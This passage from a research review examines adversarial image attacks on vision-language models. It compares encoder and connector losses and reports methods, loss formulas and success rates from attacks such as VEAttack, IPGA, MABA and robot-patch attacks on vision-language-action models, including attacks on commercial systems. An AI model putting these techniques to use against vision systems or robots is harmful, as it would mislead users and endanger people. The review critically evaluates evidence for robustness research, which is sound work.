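With 36 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.09 on clean images, 66.72 under the encoder attack and 67.30 under the connector attack, so the connector attack was again slightly weaker. Using few tokens is therefore not enough to produce the Q-Former's pattern.

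Zhang and colleagues infer that the vulnerability comes from the Q-Former's architecture. That is plausible, because an attacker can influence how a Q-Former reduces the number of tokens. A query's weights depend on the image, whereas averaging gives every patch in a block the same weight. Suppose a query gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch with a pedestrian and 0.1 to a patch of road. If a change of pixels raises the road patch's score by 2, its weight relative to the pedestrian patch's grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. The weights become 0.55 for the pedestrian and 0.45 for the road, so the resulting token contains almost as much information from the road patch as from the pedestrian patch.

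The pooling experiment doesn't test this mechanism. A direct test would be to attack a Q-Former trained with several hundred queries, or to attack an MLP model and a Q-Former model that share an encoder, language model and training data. Fang and colleagues built matched models of that kind to compare the accuracy of MLPs and resamplers, but did not attack them.

### Why attacking the encoder can be enough

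An MLP like LLaVA-1.5's processes each encoder vector separately and outputs more numbers than it receives. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove for a simplified version that a change in the encoder's output cannot disappear before it reaches the language model. Their connector is a single matrix $W$, so the visual tokens are $FW$, with one row per patch. If the attacker changes $F$ by $\Delta F$, the visual tokens change by $\Delta F\,W$, and

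$$\lVert \Delta F\,W\rVert_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta F\rVert_F .$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The number $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, the factor by which $W$ scales the direction it stretches least.

For example, take a connector that turns two numbers into three:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

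A linear connector that maps (x, y) to (2x, 0.5y, 0) has a smallest singular value of 0.5, so any change to its input produces an output change at least half as long. A change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (6, 2, 0), with a length of about 6.3. The worst case for an attacker making a change of length 5 is (0, 5), which becomes (0, 2.5, 0), half as long.

The proof assumes that the connector is linear and that its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is greater than zero. The second condition requires at least as many outputs as inputs. LLaVA-1.5's connector turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, and Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 for the 7-billion-parameter version. If that connector were one matrix, a change of length 10 in the encoder's output would move the visual tokens by at least 5.97.

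The bound doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, whose connector has two matrices with GELU between them, because GELU can shrink changes. It turns −0.5 into about −0.154 and −1 into about −0.159, so moving the input by 0.5 moves the output by only about 0.005. An attack is unlikely to fall in this flat region for thousands of hidden values at once. The bound also covers only the size of the change in the visual tokens, and a large change need not alter the answer.

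The same mathematics explains why the two losses give similar results on an MLP. If all the singular values of $W$ were equal, the connector loss would be a fixed multiple of the encoder loss, and both attacks would produce the same image. When the singular values are unequal, the connector loss gives more weight to the directions that $W$ stretches most, which aren't necessarily the directions the answer depends on.

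A connector that outputs fewer numbers than it receives is not guaranteed to pass on every change in the encoder's output. For example, if a connector turns the pair $(a, b)$ into the single number $a+b$, adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ leaves its output the same. The Q-Former in BLIP-2 outputs less than a tenth as many numbers as it receives, so near any image there are many directions in which a small change to the encoder's output has almost no effect on the visual tokens. An attack can improve its encoder loss through these changes, but they barely affect the connector loss.

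Lost directions do not fully explain this. Averaging LLaVA's tokens also erases some changes, such as an increase in one token matched by an equal decrease in its neighbour, but the pooled LLaVA did not behave like a Q-Former model.

### MLP models under a stronger encoder attack

VEAttack needs only the encoder's weights. It uses PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the altered image's patch vectors and the clean image's. The attacker doesn't need a question or a correct answer, so one altered image works for several tasks. Mei and colleagues used 100 steps and changed each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit Zhang and colleagues used.

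| Task | OpenFlamingo-9B, clean → attacked | LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO, CIDEr score) | 79.7 → 3.7 | 115.5 → 7.1 |
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 48.5 → 32.8 | 74.5 → 38.4 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 23.8 → 5.7 | 37.1 → 10.1 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE, F1 score) | 65.7 → 59.6 | 84.5 → 42.8 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, so a score of 7.1 means that LLaVA's captions had almost nothing to do with the photographs. The abstract of *VEAttack* gives a drop of 75.7% for visual question answering, which is the average for TextVQA over three models. The average drop on VQAv2 was 45.2%. Captions may suffer most because the model has little information besides the image, whereas a question often suggests its own answer. The attacked scores come from 500 images and the clean ones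 from the full datasets, but sampling can't explain differences this large.

LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about half of its VQAv2 score to an encoder attack by Mei and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues had measured a drop of only 8 points with twice the budget. The loss function accounts for part of the gap. Mei and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, which is closely related to the squared difference used in the earlier tests. It lowered the VQAv2 score only to 53.6, while cosine similarity lowered it to 38.4. Caption scores were 39.6 with Euclidean distance and 7.1 with cosine similarity. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance loss concentrates the change in a few dimensions, to which the connector may not be very sensitive. The number of steps and other differences in set-up may explain the rest of the gap.

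The choice of loss weakens the evidence that the Q-Former makes InstructBLIP easier to attack. The encoder attack that did less damage than the connector attack used a squared-difference loss, which on LLaVA is much weaker than a cosine loss. A cosine loss on InstructBLIP's encoder might do as much damage as attacking the Q-Former, in which case the Q-Former would give an attacker no advantage.

Attacks on LLaVA also worked better when they targeted only the encoder output that its connector uses. CLIP produces patch vectors and a class token, which is a single vector that summarises the image. Several earlier attacks targeted the class token, but LLaVA's connector uses only the patch vectors. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, targeting the class token lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, targeting both lowered it to 10.5, and targeting only the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1.

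Attacking the encoder alone takes less time than attacking the whole model but is not quite as effective. Mei and colleagues used an end-to-end attack for comparison, which reduced LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 and its TextVQA score to 0.0. They estimate that this attack would take 41.9 hours on the full set of COCO images, while VEAttack would take 8.5 hours with 100 steps. The eightfold speedup they claim is for a version with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, which takes 5.3 hours.

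### Do differences between the model families explain the result?

InstructBLIP and LLaVA differ in much more than the connector. InstructBLIP uses a different and larger encoder, and its Q-Former also takes the question as input. The two models were trained on different data, and InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen during training while LLaVA's was updated. Any of these differences could affect how well a model handles damaged features.

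The encoder attack, which does not use the connector's weights, lowered the InstructBLIP models' scores by 26 to 31 points and the LLaVA-1.5 models' scores by 8. Since this attack alone produced most of the gap between the two families, the connector's design may not explain it. The Q-Former may still have contributed by amplifying damage from the encoder, but the encoder itself or the language model may also have contributed.

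Other experiments found no such gap. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced VT-Attack, an early attack on the encoder (unlike VTM-Attack, which alters tokens in transit). It pushes each patch vector away from its clean value and from the centre of its original group of similar patches. It also pushes the image's summary vector away from the caption. They ran it for 1,000 steps at 8/255 on 1,000 images and scored how well each model's description matched the original picture.

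The score for LLaVA, which had a linear connector, fell 11.6 points from 31.94. The three Q-Former models, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, started from similar scores and fell 10.1, 11.8 and 10.6 points. By this measure the Q-Former models were no more fragile than LLaVA. But all four models ended between 20.3 and 20.7, which may be the score of an unrelated description. If so, this floor would hide any difference in fragility between them.

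OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, uses a CLIP encoder from OpenAI, as LLaVA does. Zhang and colleagues class Flamingo's resampler as a compressed connector. Under VEAttack, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both lost about 94% to 95% of their caption scores. On VQAv2, OpenFlamingo lost 32% of its score and LLaVA 48%. OpenFlamingo's clean score was much lower, which left less room for a drop, but these results give no sign that a compressed connector makes an encoder attack more damaging.

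Neither comparison includes an attack on the connector's output, so neither repeats the original test. The finding that a connector loss beats an encoder loss on InstructBLIP still holds for the losses and settings in that test. Zhang and colleagues use this finding to recommend uncompressed connectors where security matters, but the evidence does not support such general advice. Replacing a Q-Former with an MLP might deprive attackers of one useful loss, but the model would still be vulnerable to anyone with the encoder's weights.

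### Newer models

Most recent MLP connectors merge neighbouring patches, but the only ones Zhang and colleagues tested, LLaVA's, don't. Unlike averaging, a learned merger joins the vectors of several patches into one long vector and passes it through the MLP, whose learned weights determine what is kept. If the output is shorter than the joined input, the bound from *VEAttack* no longer applies, and a loss on the connector's output could in principle guide the attack better. In Qwen3-VL, a loss on the main connector's output also leaves out what the language model receives through the DeepStack routes.

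Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four newer models through the encoder: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. They note that some models give access to image features only after a projection module, so the attack on those models may actually target the connector. They did not compare connector types.

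The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of these models' parameters, so attacking it alone takes less computation than attacking the whole model. On a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, attacking the whole model used 35 to 38 GB, and attacking only the encoder used 10 to 13 GB. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while the end-to-end attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. End-to-end attacks don't always fail on such models, though, since VMA usually succeeded on the related Qwen2-VL.

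The success rates below are for the smallest perturbation budget that Zini and colleagues used, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly 13/255, well above the usual 8/255. An untargeted attack counted as successful if a separate language model judged that the description of the altered image differed in meaning from the original description. A targeted attack counted as successful if the description matched a second, randomly chosen picture.

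| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

None of these four models uses a Q-Former, yet attacks that only sought a wrong description succeeded almost every time on all of them. Their targeted success rates differ by a factor of 20, so models without a Q-Former can vary widely. With larger budgets, the targeted rate rose on Qwen2.5-VL, reaching 25.0% at a budget of 0.2, but stayed below 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues don't explain Phi's resistance. Since their targeted attack also minimises a squared difference, a better loss might overcome it.

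### Which feature directions are fragile?

The size of a change to the features is a poor predictor of its effect, so it would help to know which directions matter most. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues examined the directions that matrices almost erase in Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, both in the connector and in the rest of the model. Their white-box image attack pushes internal vectors towards the directions that the next matrix almost erases.

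An attacker can nearly erase what a vector represents by turning it toward a direction that the connector shrinks. For example, suppose the connector is a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.001. It maps a clean vector (5, 0) to (10, 0), but if the attacker turns the vector to (0, 5), the output is (0, 0.005). This is consistent with the bound from *VEAttack*, which guarantees only that the output changes by at least a tiny amount, because the smallest singular value is 0.001. The actual change is about 10.

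Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that many matrices nearly erase some input directions. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 25% of the matrices they examined in Qwen2.5-VL, 28% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12% in Gemma 3. Strong amplification was rarer. Between 11% and 19% of the matrices had a largest singular value above 10, and almost none had one above 100.

They then tested on Qwen2.5-VL whether the attack depends on these directions. Pushing the internal vectors towards the directions that the next matrix weakens most damaged the descriptions badly, while pushing them towards the ones it amplifies most did little. When they tuned the attack for this model, the best setting kept only the part of the loss that pushes vectors towards the weakened directions. It dropped the part that drives the altered image's vectors away from the clean image's. An ordinary feature attack that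 ignores singular values also pushed vectors towards the weakened directions in some of the language model's layers, though not in its attention layers.

The comparison between models is less convincing. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say their attack has a larger advantage on Qwen2.5-VL because that model has the highest proportion of nearly erased directions, but in their own counts LLaVA-1.5 has the higher proportion at every threshold where the two differ. The counts also record only whether a matrix has at least one such direction, not how many. For "LLaVA-1.5" they cite the paper on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a different model, so there is some doubt about which one they tested.

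Their totals combine the encoder, the connector and the language model, so they don't show how fragile the connector is by itself. Mei and colleagues measured a value of 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5's connector, which would put it far from the dangerous range, but they give only one number for a connector with two matrices. A connector whose output is shorter than its input must discard some directions, and an attacker could try to push the image's features into them.

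## Does aiming at the connector help against models the attacker cannot inspect?

Attackers who can't inspect a model have to craft an image on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. Four recent attacks add a connector, or an imitation of one, to the surrogate, and all four usually beat attacks that use only an encoder. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the connector, because most of the comparisons also change the loss, the surrogate encoder or the use of captions.

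### Why encoder attacks transfer poorly

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that an image made on a surrogate encoder must meet to fool another model. The image must disturb the victim's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate. The disturbance must then get through the victim's connector and language model and change the reply. A surrogate connector could help mainly with the second condition, because a loss on the connector's output ignores encoder changes that the connector discards.

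Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested whether different models rely on the same parts of a picture. They ranked each picture's patches by importance in each model and compared the top 20%. Their overlap score is the number of patches in both models' top 20% divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 20% would share about 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, so the score expected by chance is about 0.11.

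| Compared with LLaVA's important patches | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| Attention in CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| Patches relevant to a caption (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.223 | 0.325 |

In the first row, the patches that CLIP attends to match those that matter to LLaVA no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. Grad-ECLIP finds the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between an image and a caption. About 36% of its top patches are also among LLaVA's, compared with 20% by chance. VT-Attack, the early encoder attack, largely misses these caption-relevant patches. The size of its feature changes has a rank correlation of only 0.05 with caption relevance.

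Their own attack, the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), uses no connector. A captioning model such as GPT-4o describes the picture, Grad-ECLIP finds the regions that match the description, and the attacker spends more of the perturbation budget there. For an image of $R\times R$ pixels with relevance map $M$, the limit at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\epsilon(i,j)=r\epsilon+\frac{M(i,j)}{\sum_{x,y}M(x,y)}\,(1-r)\,\epsilon R^2 .$$

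Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 brightness steps, $r$ is one half, and a quarter of the pixels are equally relevant while the rest are irrelevant. Irrelevant pixels may then change by up to 4 steps and relevant ones by up to 20. The average limit is still 8, but an attack that caps every pixel at 8 could not change any pixel by 20.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that GDA transfers better than earlier encoder attacks to open and commercial models. A caption can therefore improve transfer even when the attack does not use a connector. Three of the four connector attacks also use captions or other text, so their transfer may not be due to the connector alone.

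### IPGA: a Q-Former without a language model

In 2025, Cao and colleagues published the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), which crafts images using a vision encoder and a Q-Former that has finished only its first training stage. They expect these images to transfer to many models because the Q-Former has not adapted to any particular language model.

The attacker chooses a target caption and also needs a caption of the original picture. Three losses reuse the Q-Former's training objectives, with the target caption in place of the correct one. The contrastive loss compares each of the 32 query outputs $q_i$ with the vectors of the two captions, $e_{\text{tar}}$ and $e_{\text{clean}}$, and keeps the best match for each:

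$$s_{\text{tar}}=\max_i\cos(q_i,e_{\text{tar}}),\qquad s_{\text{clean}}=\max\!\left(\max_i\cos(q_i,e_{\text{clean}})-s_{\text{tar}},\,0\right),$$

$$L_{\text{contrastive}}=\gamma\,s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{tar}} .$$

The attacker minimises this loss, with $\gamma=1$. Suppose the best match is 0.30 for the original caption and 0.18 for the target. Then $s_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.12 and the loss is −0.06. Once the target's match rises to 0.35 and the original's falls to 0.25, $s_{\text{clean}}$ is zero and the loss is −0.35. From then on, lowering the original's match further does not reduce the loss, so the attacker only has to raise the target's.

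The generation loss works similarly. The Q-Former's text half predicts a caption from the query outputs, and the loss falls as the target caption becomes more probable. A penalty applies while the original caption is more probable than the target. The matching loss falls as the Q-Former's matching classifier becomes more likely to label the target caption a match and the original a non-match.

When the goal is to change the whole picture's meaning, IPGA also uses an encoder loss, which pulls CLIP's image vector towards the target caption and away from the original:

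$$L_{\text{IPGA}}=\alpha\,L_{\text{Q-Former}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{encoder}},\qquad \alpha=0.25 .$$

Cao and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs over 200 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Each photograph's target was a randomly chosen COCO caption. GPT-4 judged whether the victim model's description fully matched the target.

| Target model | Encoder loss towards the caption (MF-it) | Best rival attack | IPGA |
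|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 60.8% | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.9% | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.9% | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA-13B | 37.6% | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 28.7% | 34.2% | 40.4% |

IPGA beats the next-best attack by 6 to 13 points on the first three models, which have Q-Formers, and by 2 to 6 points on the two LLaVA models, which don't. On the first four models, the next-best attack is Chain-of-Attack, which uses a captioning model to describe the altered image at every step. Chain-of-Attack beats MF-it by 9 to 15 points without a connector loss, another sign that better use of text helps.

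Cao and colleagues call these tests black-box, but their surrogate used the same pretrained encoder as each open target. The tests are closer to grey-box under the definition Zhang and colleagues used for their connector comparison. Sharing an encoder largely satisfies the first transfer condition in advance, so the table provides little evidence about targets with unfamiliar encoders.

### Changing one detail and keeping the rest

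An attacker may want to change the colour of a pedestrian's coat without disturbing the road behind it. For this, Cao and colleagues add a term called residual query alignment and name the combined attack IPGA-R. At each step, the attack selects the three query outputs most similar to the target text and leaves them free to change. It penalises movement in the other 29:

$$L_{\text{res}}=\sum_{i\in\text{other }29}\lVert q_i^{\text{adv}}-q_i^{\text{clean}}\rVert^2 .$$

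This term has a weight of $10^{-4}$ in the total loss. It relies on different queries carrying different parts of the scene. In one example, the attacker wanted a brown house to look red. The best query's similarity to "red" rose from 0.18 to 0.36, while the similarity to a boy's "snowsuit" stayed about the same.

The main test paired a question about the targeted detail with a question about another part of the same image. Cao and colleagues kept only the 1,065 cases in which all five models answered both questions correctly before the attack, so an attack that affected only the targeted detail would leave accuracy on the other question at 100%. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on the other question.

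| Target model | Chain-of-Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7 / 60.9 | 83.0 / 80.6 | 83.3 / 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8 / 70.1 | 83.2 / 80.5 | 85.8 / 86.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7 / 65.8 | 66.6 / 70.8 | 66.9 / 74.2 |
| LLaVA-13B | 61.2 / 64.6 | 66.3 / 74.7 | 65.5 / 76.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 51.6 / 74.0 | 53.9 / 82.3 | 52.4 / 83.4 |

The Q-Former losses improved precision more than success rate. On BLIP-2, IPGA's success rate was only 1.3 points higher than Chain-of-Attack's, but the share of unrelated answers it preserved was almost 20 points higher. The residual term added another 1 to 6 points of precision across the five models, but 14% to 26% of the unrelated answers still became wrong.

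### What the ablations isolate

The best evidence that the Q-Former matters comes from varying $\alpha$, the weight of its losses, from 0 (encoder loss only) to 1 (Q-Former losses only). Cao and colleagues found that captions came closest to the target at $\alpha=0.25$, so adding the Q-Former losses improved on the encoder loss alone. For attacks on a single detail, their method sets $\alpha$ to 1, but they give 0 when describing the experiments. The 0 is probably a slip, since they write in the same sentence that only the Q-Former losses apply.

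In this comparison, the surrogate gains a small captioning model as well as a connector, because the first-stage Q-Former is both. When Cao and colleagues tested the three losses separately, the generation loss had the greatest influence. That loss depends on the Q-Former's ability to write text, which BLIP-2 no longer uses once it has a language model. The gain may therefore come from adding a captioner to the surrogate, whether or not it resembles the victim's connector. An attack through a captioning model of similar size but without a Q-Former would help separate these explanations.

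Pushing the image away from the original caption also helps. The scores were lowest when $\gamma$ was set to zero, which removes this push from all three Q-Former losses. MF-it only pulls the image towards the target, so part of IPGA's lead over MF-it may come from the push.

Cao and colleagues compare the unfinished Q-Former with encoders but not with a finished Q-Former, so the choice of an unfinished one remains untested. IPGA also needs more computation than MF-it, a simple encoder attack. With 200 steps each, IPGA takes 61 seconds per image and MF-it takes 22. Chain-of-Attack is slower than both, at 94 seconds.

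### GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5

IPGA rarely succeeds against commercial models. Cao and colleagues attacked single details in 500 GQA images and submitted the resulting images to "GPT-4" and "Gemini-2.5", without giving exact versions or test dates.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MF-it | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Chain-of-Attack | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| IPGA | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| IPGA-R | 16.6% | 8.2% |

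On GPT-4, IPGA-R succeeded on 31 more images than MF-it, a difference too large to be chance. On Gemini, it succeeded on 10 more, which could easily be chance, although plain IPGA had a clearer lead of 22. Both models still answered about 92% or 93% of the unrelated questions correctly, but this is weak evidence that the attack is precise, because it seldom did any damage.

Some successes were partial. For one image with the target caption "A dog laying on a bed with a pillow on top of it", GPT-4 described a mosaic-tiled bench with a small dog curled up on its red cushion.

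### MABA: an imitation connector

*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA) on targets with different encoders. MABA is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model's description no longer fits the picture. The surrogate is CLIP ViT-L/14, which none of the open target models uses, and the perturbation budget is 16/255, twice IPGA's.

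One part of the attack makes the patches of an image harder to tell apart. At several encoder layers, the attacker subtracts the average patch vector from every patch vector. The singular values of the result measure how strong each pattern of difference between the patches is. The loss is the sum of the ten largest singular values, each raised to the power 2.5, averaged over the layers. The exponent concentrates the attack on the strongest patterns. For example, with singular values of 4 and 1, halving the 4 lowers the loss by 26.3, while halving the 1 lowers it by 0.8.

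The other part imitates a connector. Li, Yang and colleagues train a matrix that maps CLIP's image vector and caption vector into a smaller space while keeping as much mutual information between them as possible. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. To estimate it, they use a scoring function $m$ that should be high for an image with its own caption and low for an image with a random one:

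$$I \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{own caption}}[m]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random caption}}\!\left[e^{m}\right].$$

Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and each caption names the right animal. Let the score $m$ be 3 when image and caption agree and 0 otherwise. A random caption agrees half the time, so the bound is $3-\log\frac{e^3+1}{2}$, or about 0.64. Raising the matching score above 3 brings the bound closer to the true value, $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Training adjusts the scoring function and the matrix together to maximise the bound. The attack then alters the image to minimise its cosine similarity to the caption after both pass through the matrix.

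This surrogate only loosely imitates a connector. It reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 676, using a matrix whose columns are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), so comparing two vectors after this mapping is the same as comparing them after deleting 92 directions. LLaVA-1.5's connector instead converts each patch vector separately into a vector with more numbers.

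The choice of training data may also have inflated the results. Li, Yang and colleagues trained the matrix on the images and captions of a COCO test split, then drew their 1,000 test images from the same split. Attackers could do the same with pictures they already have and can caption, but the results don't show how well a matrix trained once would work on new pictures.

GPT-4o scored how well each model's caption matched human-written captions, with 100 as the best score. FOA, the strongest competing attack on most models, is targeted and uses three CLIP encoders.

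| Model | Clean images | FOA | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 77.3 | 72.0 | 56.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 57.5 | 43.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.9 | 47.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 79.6 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 43.0 | 27.2 |

On average, MABA removed about 58% of the clean score and FOA about 33%. The gap was smaller for questions about images, where MABA lowered accuracy by 6.6 points more than FOA on average.

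The comparison favours MABA because the score measures only how much of the original meaning is lost. FOA has to move the image towards a particular picture, while MABA can move it in any harmful direction. The three other attacks in this test are all targeted encoder attacks. MABA also uses image augmentation taken from DRA, an earlier untargeted attack.

A second experiment, on models that match pictures with captions, gives a fairer comparison. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, MABA stopped the model TCL from ranking the correct caption first in 68.4% of cases, compared with 58.7% for SA-AET, the best rival, and 49.3% for DRA. MABA is therefore stronger than other attacks with similar goals. But these matching models have no connector leading to a large language model, so the gain cannot come from imitating a connector.

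Li, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the patch-difference loss but did not remove the imitation connector by itself, so the connector's contribution is unknown.

The results don't suggest that the victim's connector type matters much. LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4-Multimodal, which use MLP connectors, lost 48% and 64% of their caption scores. MiniCPM-o, which has the same kind of encoder but uses a resampler instead of an MLP, lost 62%. Encoder size may matter more. InternVL3 versions with a 6-billion-parameter encoder withstood the attack better than those with a 300-million-parameter one, though they also had larger language models.

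MABA also harmed three commercial models.

| Model | Caption score, clean → attacked | Question accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5 → 42.1 | 80.9% → 62.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 → 44.0 | 72.4% → 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 → 39.1 | 79.7% → 57.9% |

These are large losses for models that the attacker could neither inspect nor query while making the images. They are much larger than IPGA's success rates might suggest, but MABA had twice the pixel budget and needed only to cause a wrong answer. Li, Yang and colleagues give no results for rival attacks on these three models, so the table doesn't show whether the imitation connector helped.

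### From images to videos

An attack on an image model can also transfer to models that process video. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang et al., AAAI 2026) uses BLIP-2 and two other Q-Former models as surrogates. Its attack, I2V-MLLM, changes pixel values by up to 16/255 and combines three losses. The first pushes the encoder's features, averaged over time and over space, away from their clean values. The second does the same to the Q-Former's output. The third makes that output less similar to captions of the video.

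The attack divides a video into short clips and optimises a perturbation for the first frame of each. These key frames make up 30% of the video by default. The attacker doesn't know which frames the victim will sample, so the attack copies each perturbation to every frame in its clip.

Huang and colleagues compared I2V-MLLM with I2V, which uses a CLIP encoder and perturbs every frame separately. The table gives the accuracy of four video models on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos. I2V-MLLM used BLIP-2 as its surrogate model.

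| Model | Clean videos | I2V | I2V-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 51.5% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 46.5% | 17.1% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the attack success rate instead, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly before the attack but gets wrong afterwards. I2V-MLLM averages 58.0% and I2V 35.8%. But this measure ignores wrong answers that become right, so one weak attack scored 20.7% on Video-LLaMA even though the model's accuracy rose slightly. On MSRVTT-QA, a second set of questions, I2V-MLLM's average is 58.26% in the abstract but 60.76% in the results table.

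Copying perturbations to neighbouring frames raises I2V-MLLM's average success rate on MSVD-QA from 32.7% to 58.0%. But I2V already perturbs every frame, so copying doesn't explain why I2V-MLLM outperforms I2V.

The connector losses seem to help. Huang and colleagues ran the attack with only the encoder loss, with only the two connector losses, and with all three, and the attack was strongest with all three. The surrogate was the same each time, but the connector losses also add captions. GPT-4o-mini wrote those captions from the test questions and their correct answers, so the attack used information about the questions it would be tested on.

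Shared components probably help the attack too. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA both use BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, and they lost the most accuracy. But I2V-MLLM also clearly beat I2V on the other two models.

### Patches against simulated robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a public vision-language model, called its ancestor. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has only this ancestor and a public set of robot images with instructions. The attacker makes a printed-style patch that covers 5% of the camera image and whose pixels may take any value.

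The first of their losses compares the ancestor's visual tokens with and without the patch. Let $\hat v_i$ and $\hat v_i'$ be the clean and patched tokens at position $i$, scaled to length 1. The attacker minimises

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_i'/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j'/\tau)}+2\,\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_i'\right].$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the first part distinguishes between similarities. The first part falls when a clean token resembles patched tokens at other positions more than the patched token at its own position. If every clean token had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with every patched token, the positions would be indistinguishable, but the patched tokens would still carry much of their original content. The second part keeps pushing that similarity down. The sum runs over the whole image, so the patch has to disturb tokens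 outside the area it covers.

A second loss works inside the language model and suppresses signs of the objects, attributes and positions mentioned in the instruction. The joint attack starts with the token loss and adds the second loss later.

Pang and colleagues tested the patches on OpenVLA and UniVLA, both derived from Prismatic-7B. The figures are average task completion rates in LIBERO, a simulation with four groups of ten tasks.

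| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% |
| Encoder loss (EDPA, adapted) | 46.2% | 59.1% |
| Visual-token loss | 35.5% | 48.1% |
| Joint attack | 33.2% | 46.0% |

A patch of random noise would cause more than half of the joint attack's damage. The remaining 16 and 22 points are still substantial. The visual-token loss uses no text and beats the encoder loss by 11 points on both models, which is the best evidence among the four attacks that measuring the loss after the connector helps in itself. But even this comparison changes the loss formula as well as where the attacker measures the loss.

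How well a patch transfers depends on whether it was made on the target's ancestor. OpenVLA completed 43.8% of its tasks under joint-attack patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder. It completed 48.7% under patches made on PaliGemma-3B, which did no more damage than random noise. The joint attack also had little effect on π0.5, a robot model that descends from PaliGemma. π0.5 completed 96.6% of its tasks without a patch, 94.6% with random noise and 93.6% with the joint attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that extensive fine-tuning may have changed the features π0.5 inherited, and that its method of refining each movement over many steps may smooth out disturbances. They did not test the two explanations separately.

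All these success rates come from simulation. Pang and colleagues also optimised and tested patches on real photographs of robots at work, but they did not test a physical robot. Patches optimised on the photographs worked about as well in the simulator as those optimised on simulated images. Tests on static images can show that a patch changes the robot's next planned movement, but not whether the robot would recover or fail its task. Real printing, lighting and camera angles could also weaken a patch, although the optimisation included random rotation, brightness changes and noise.

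### Tests on models from 2026

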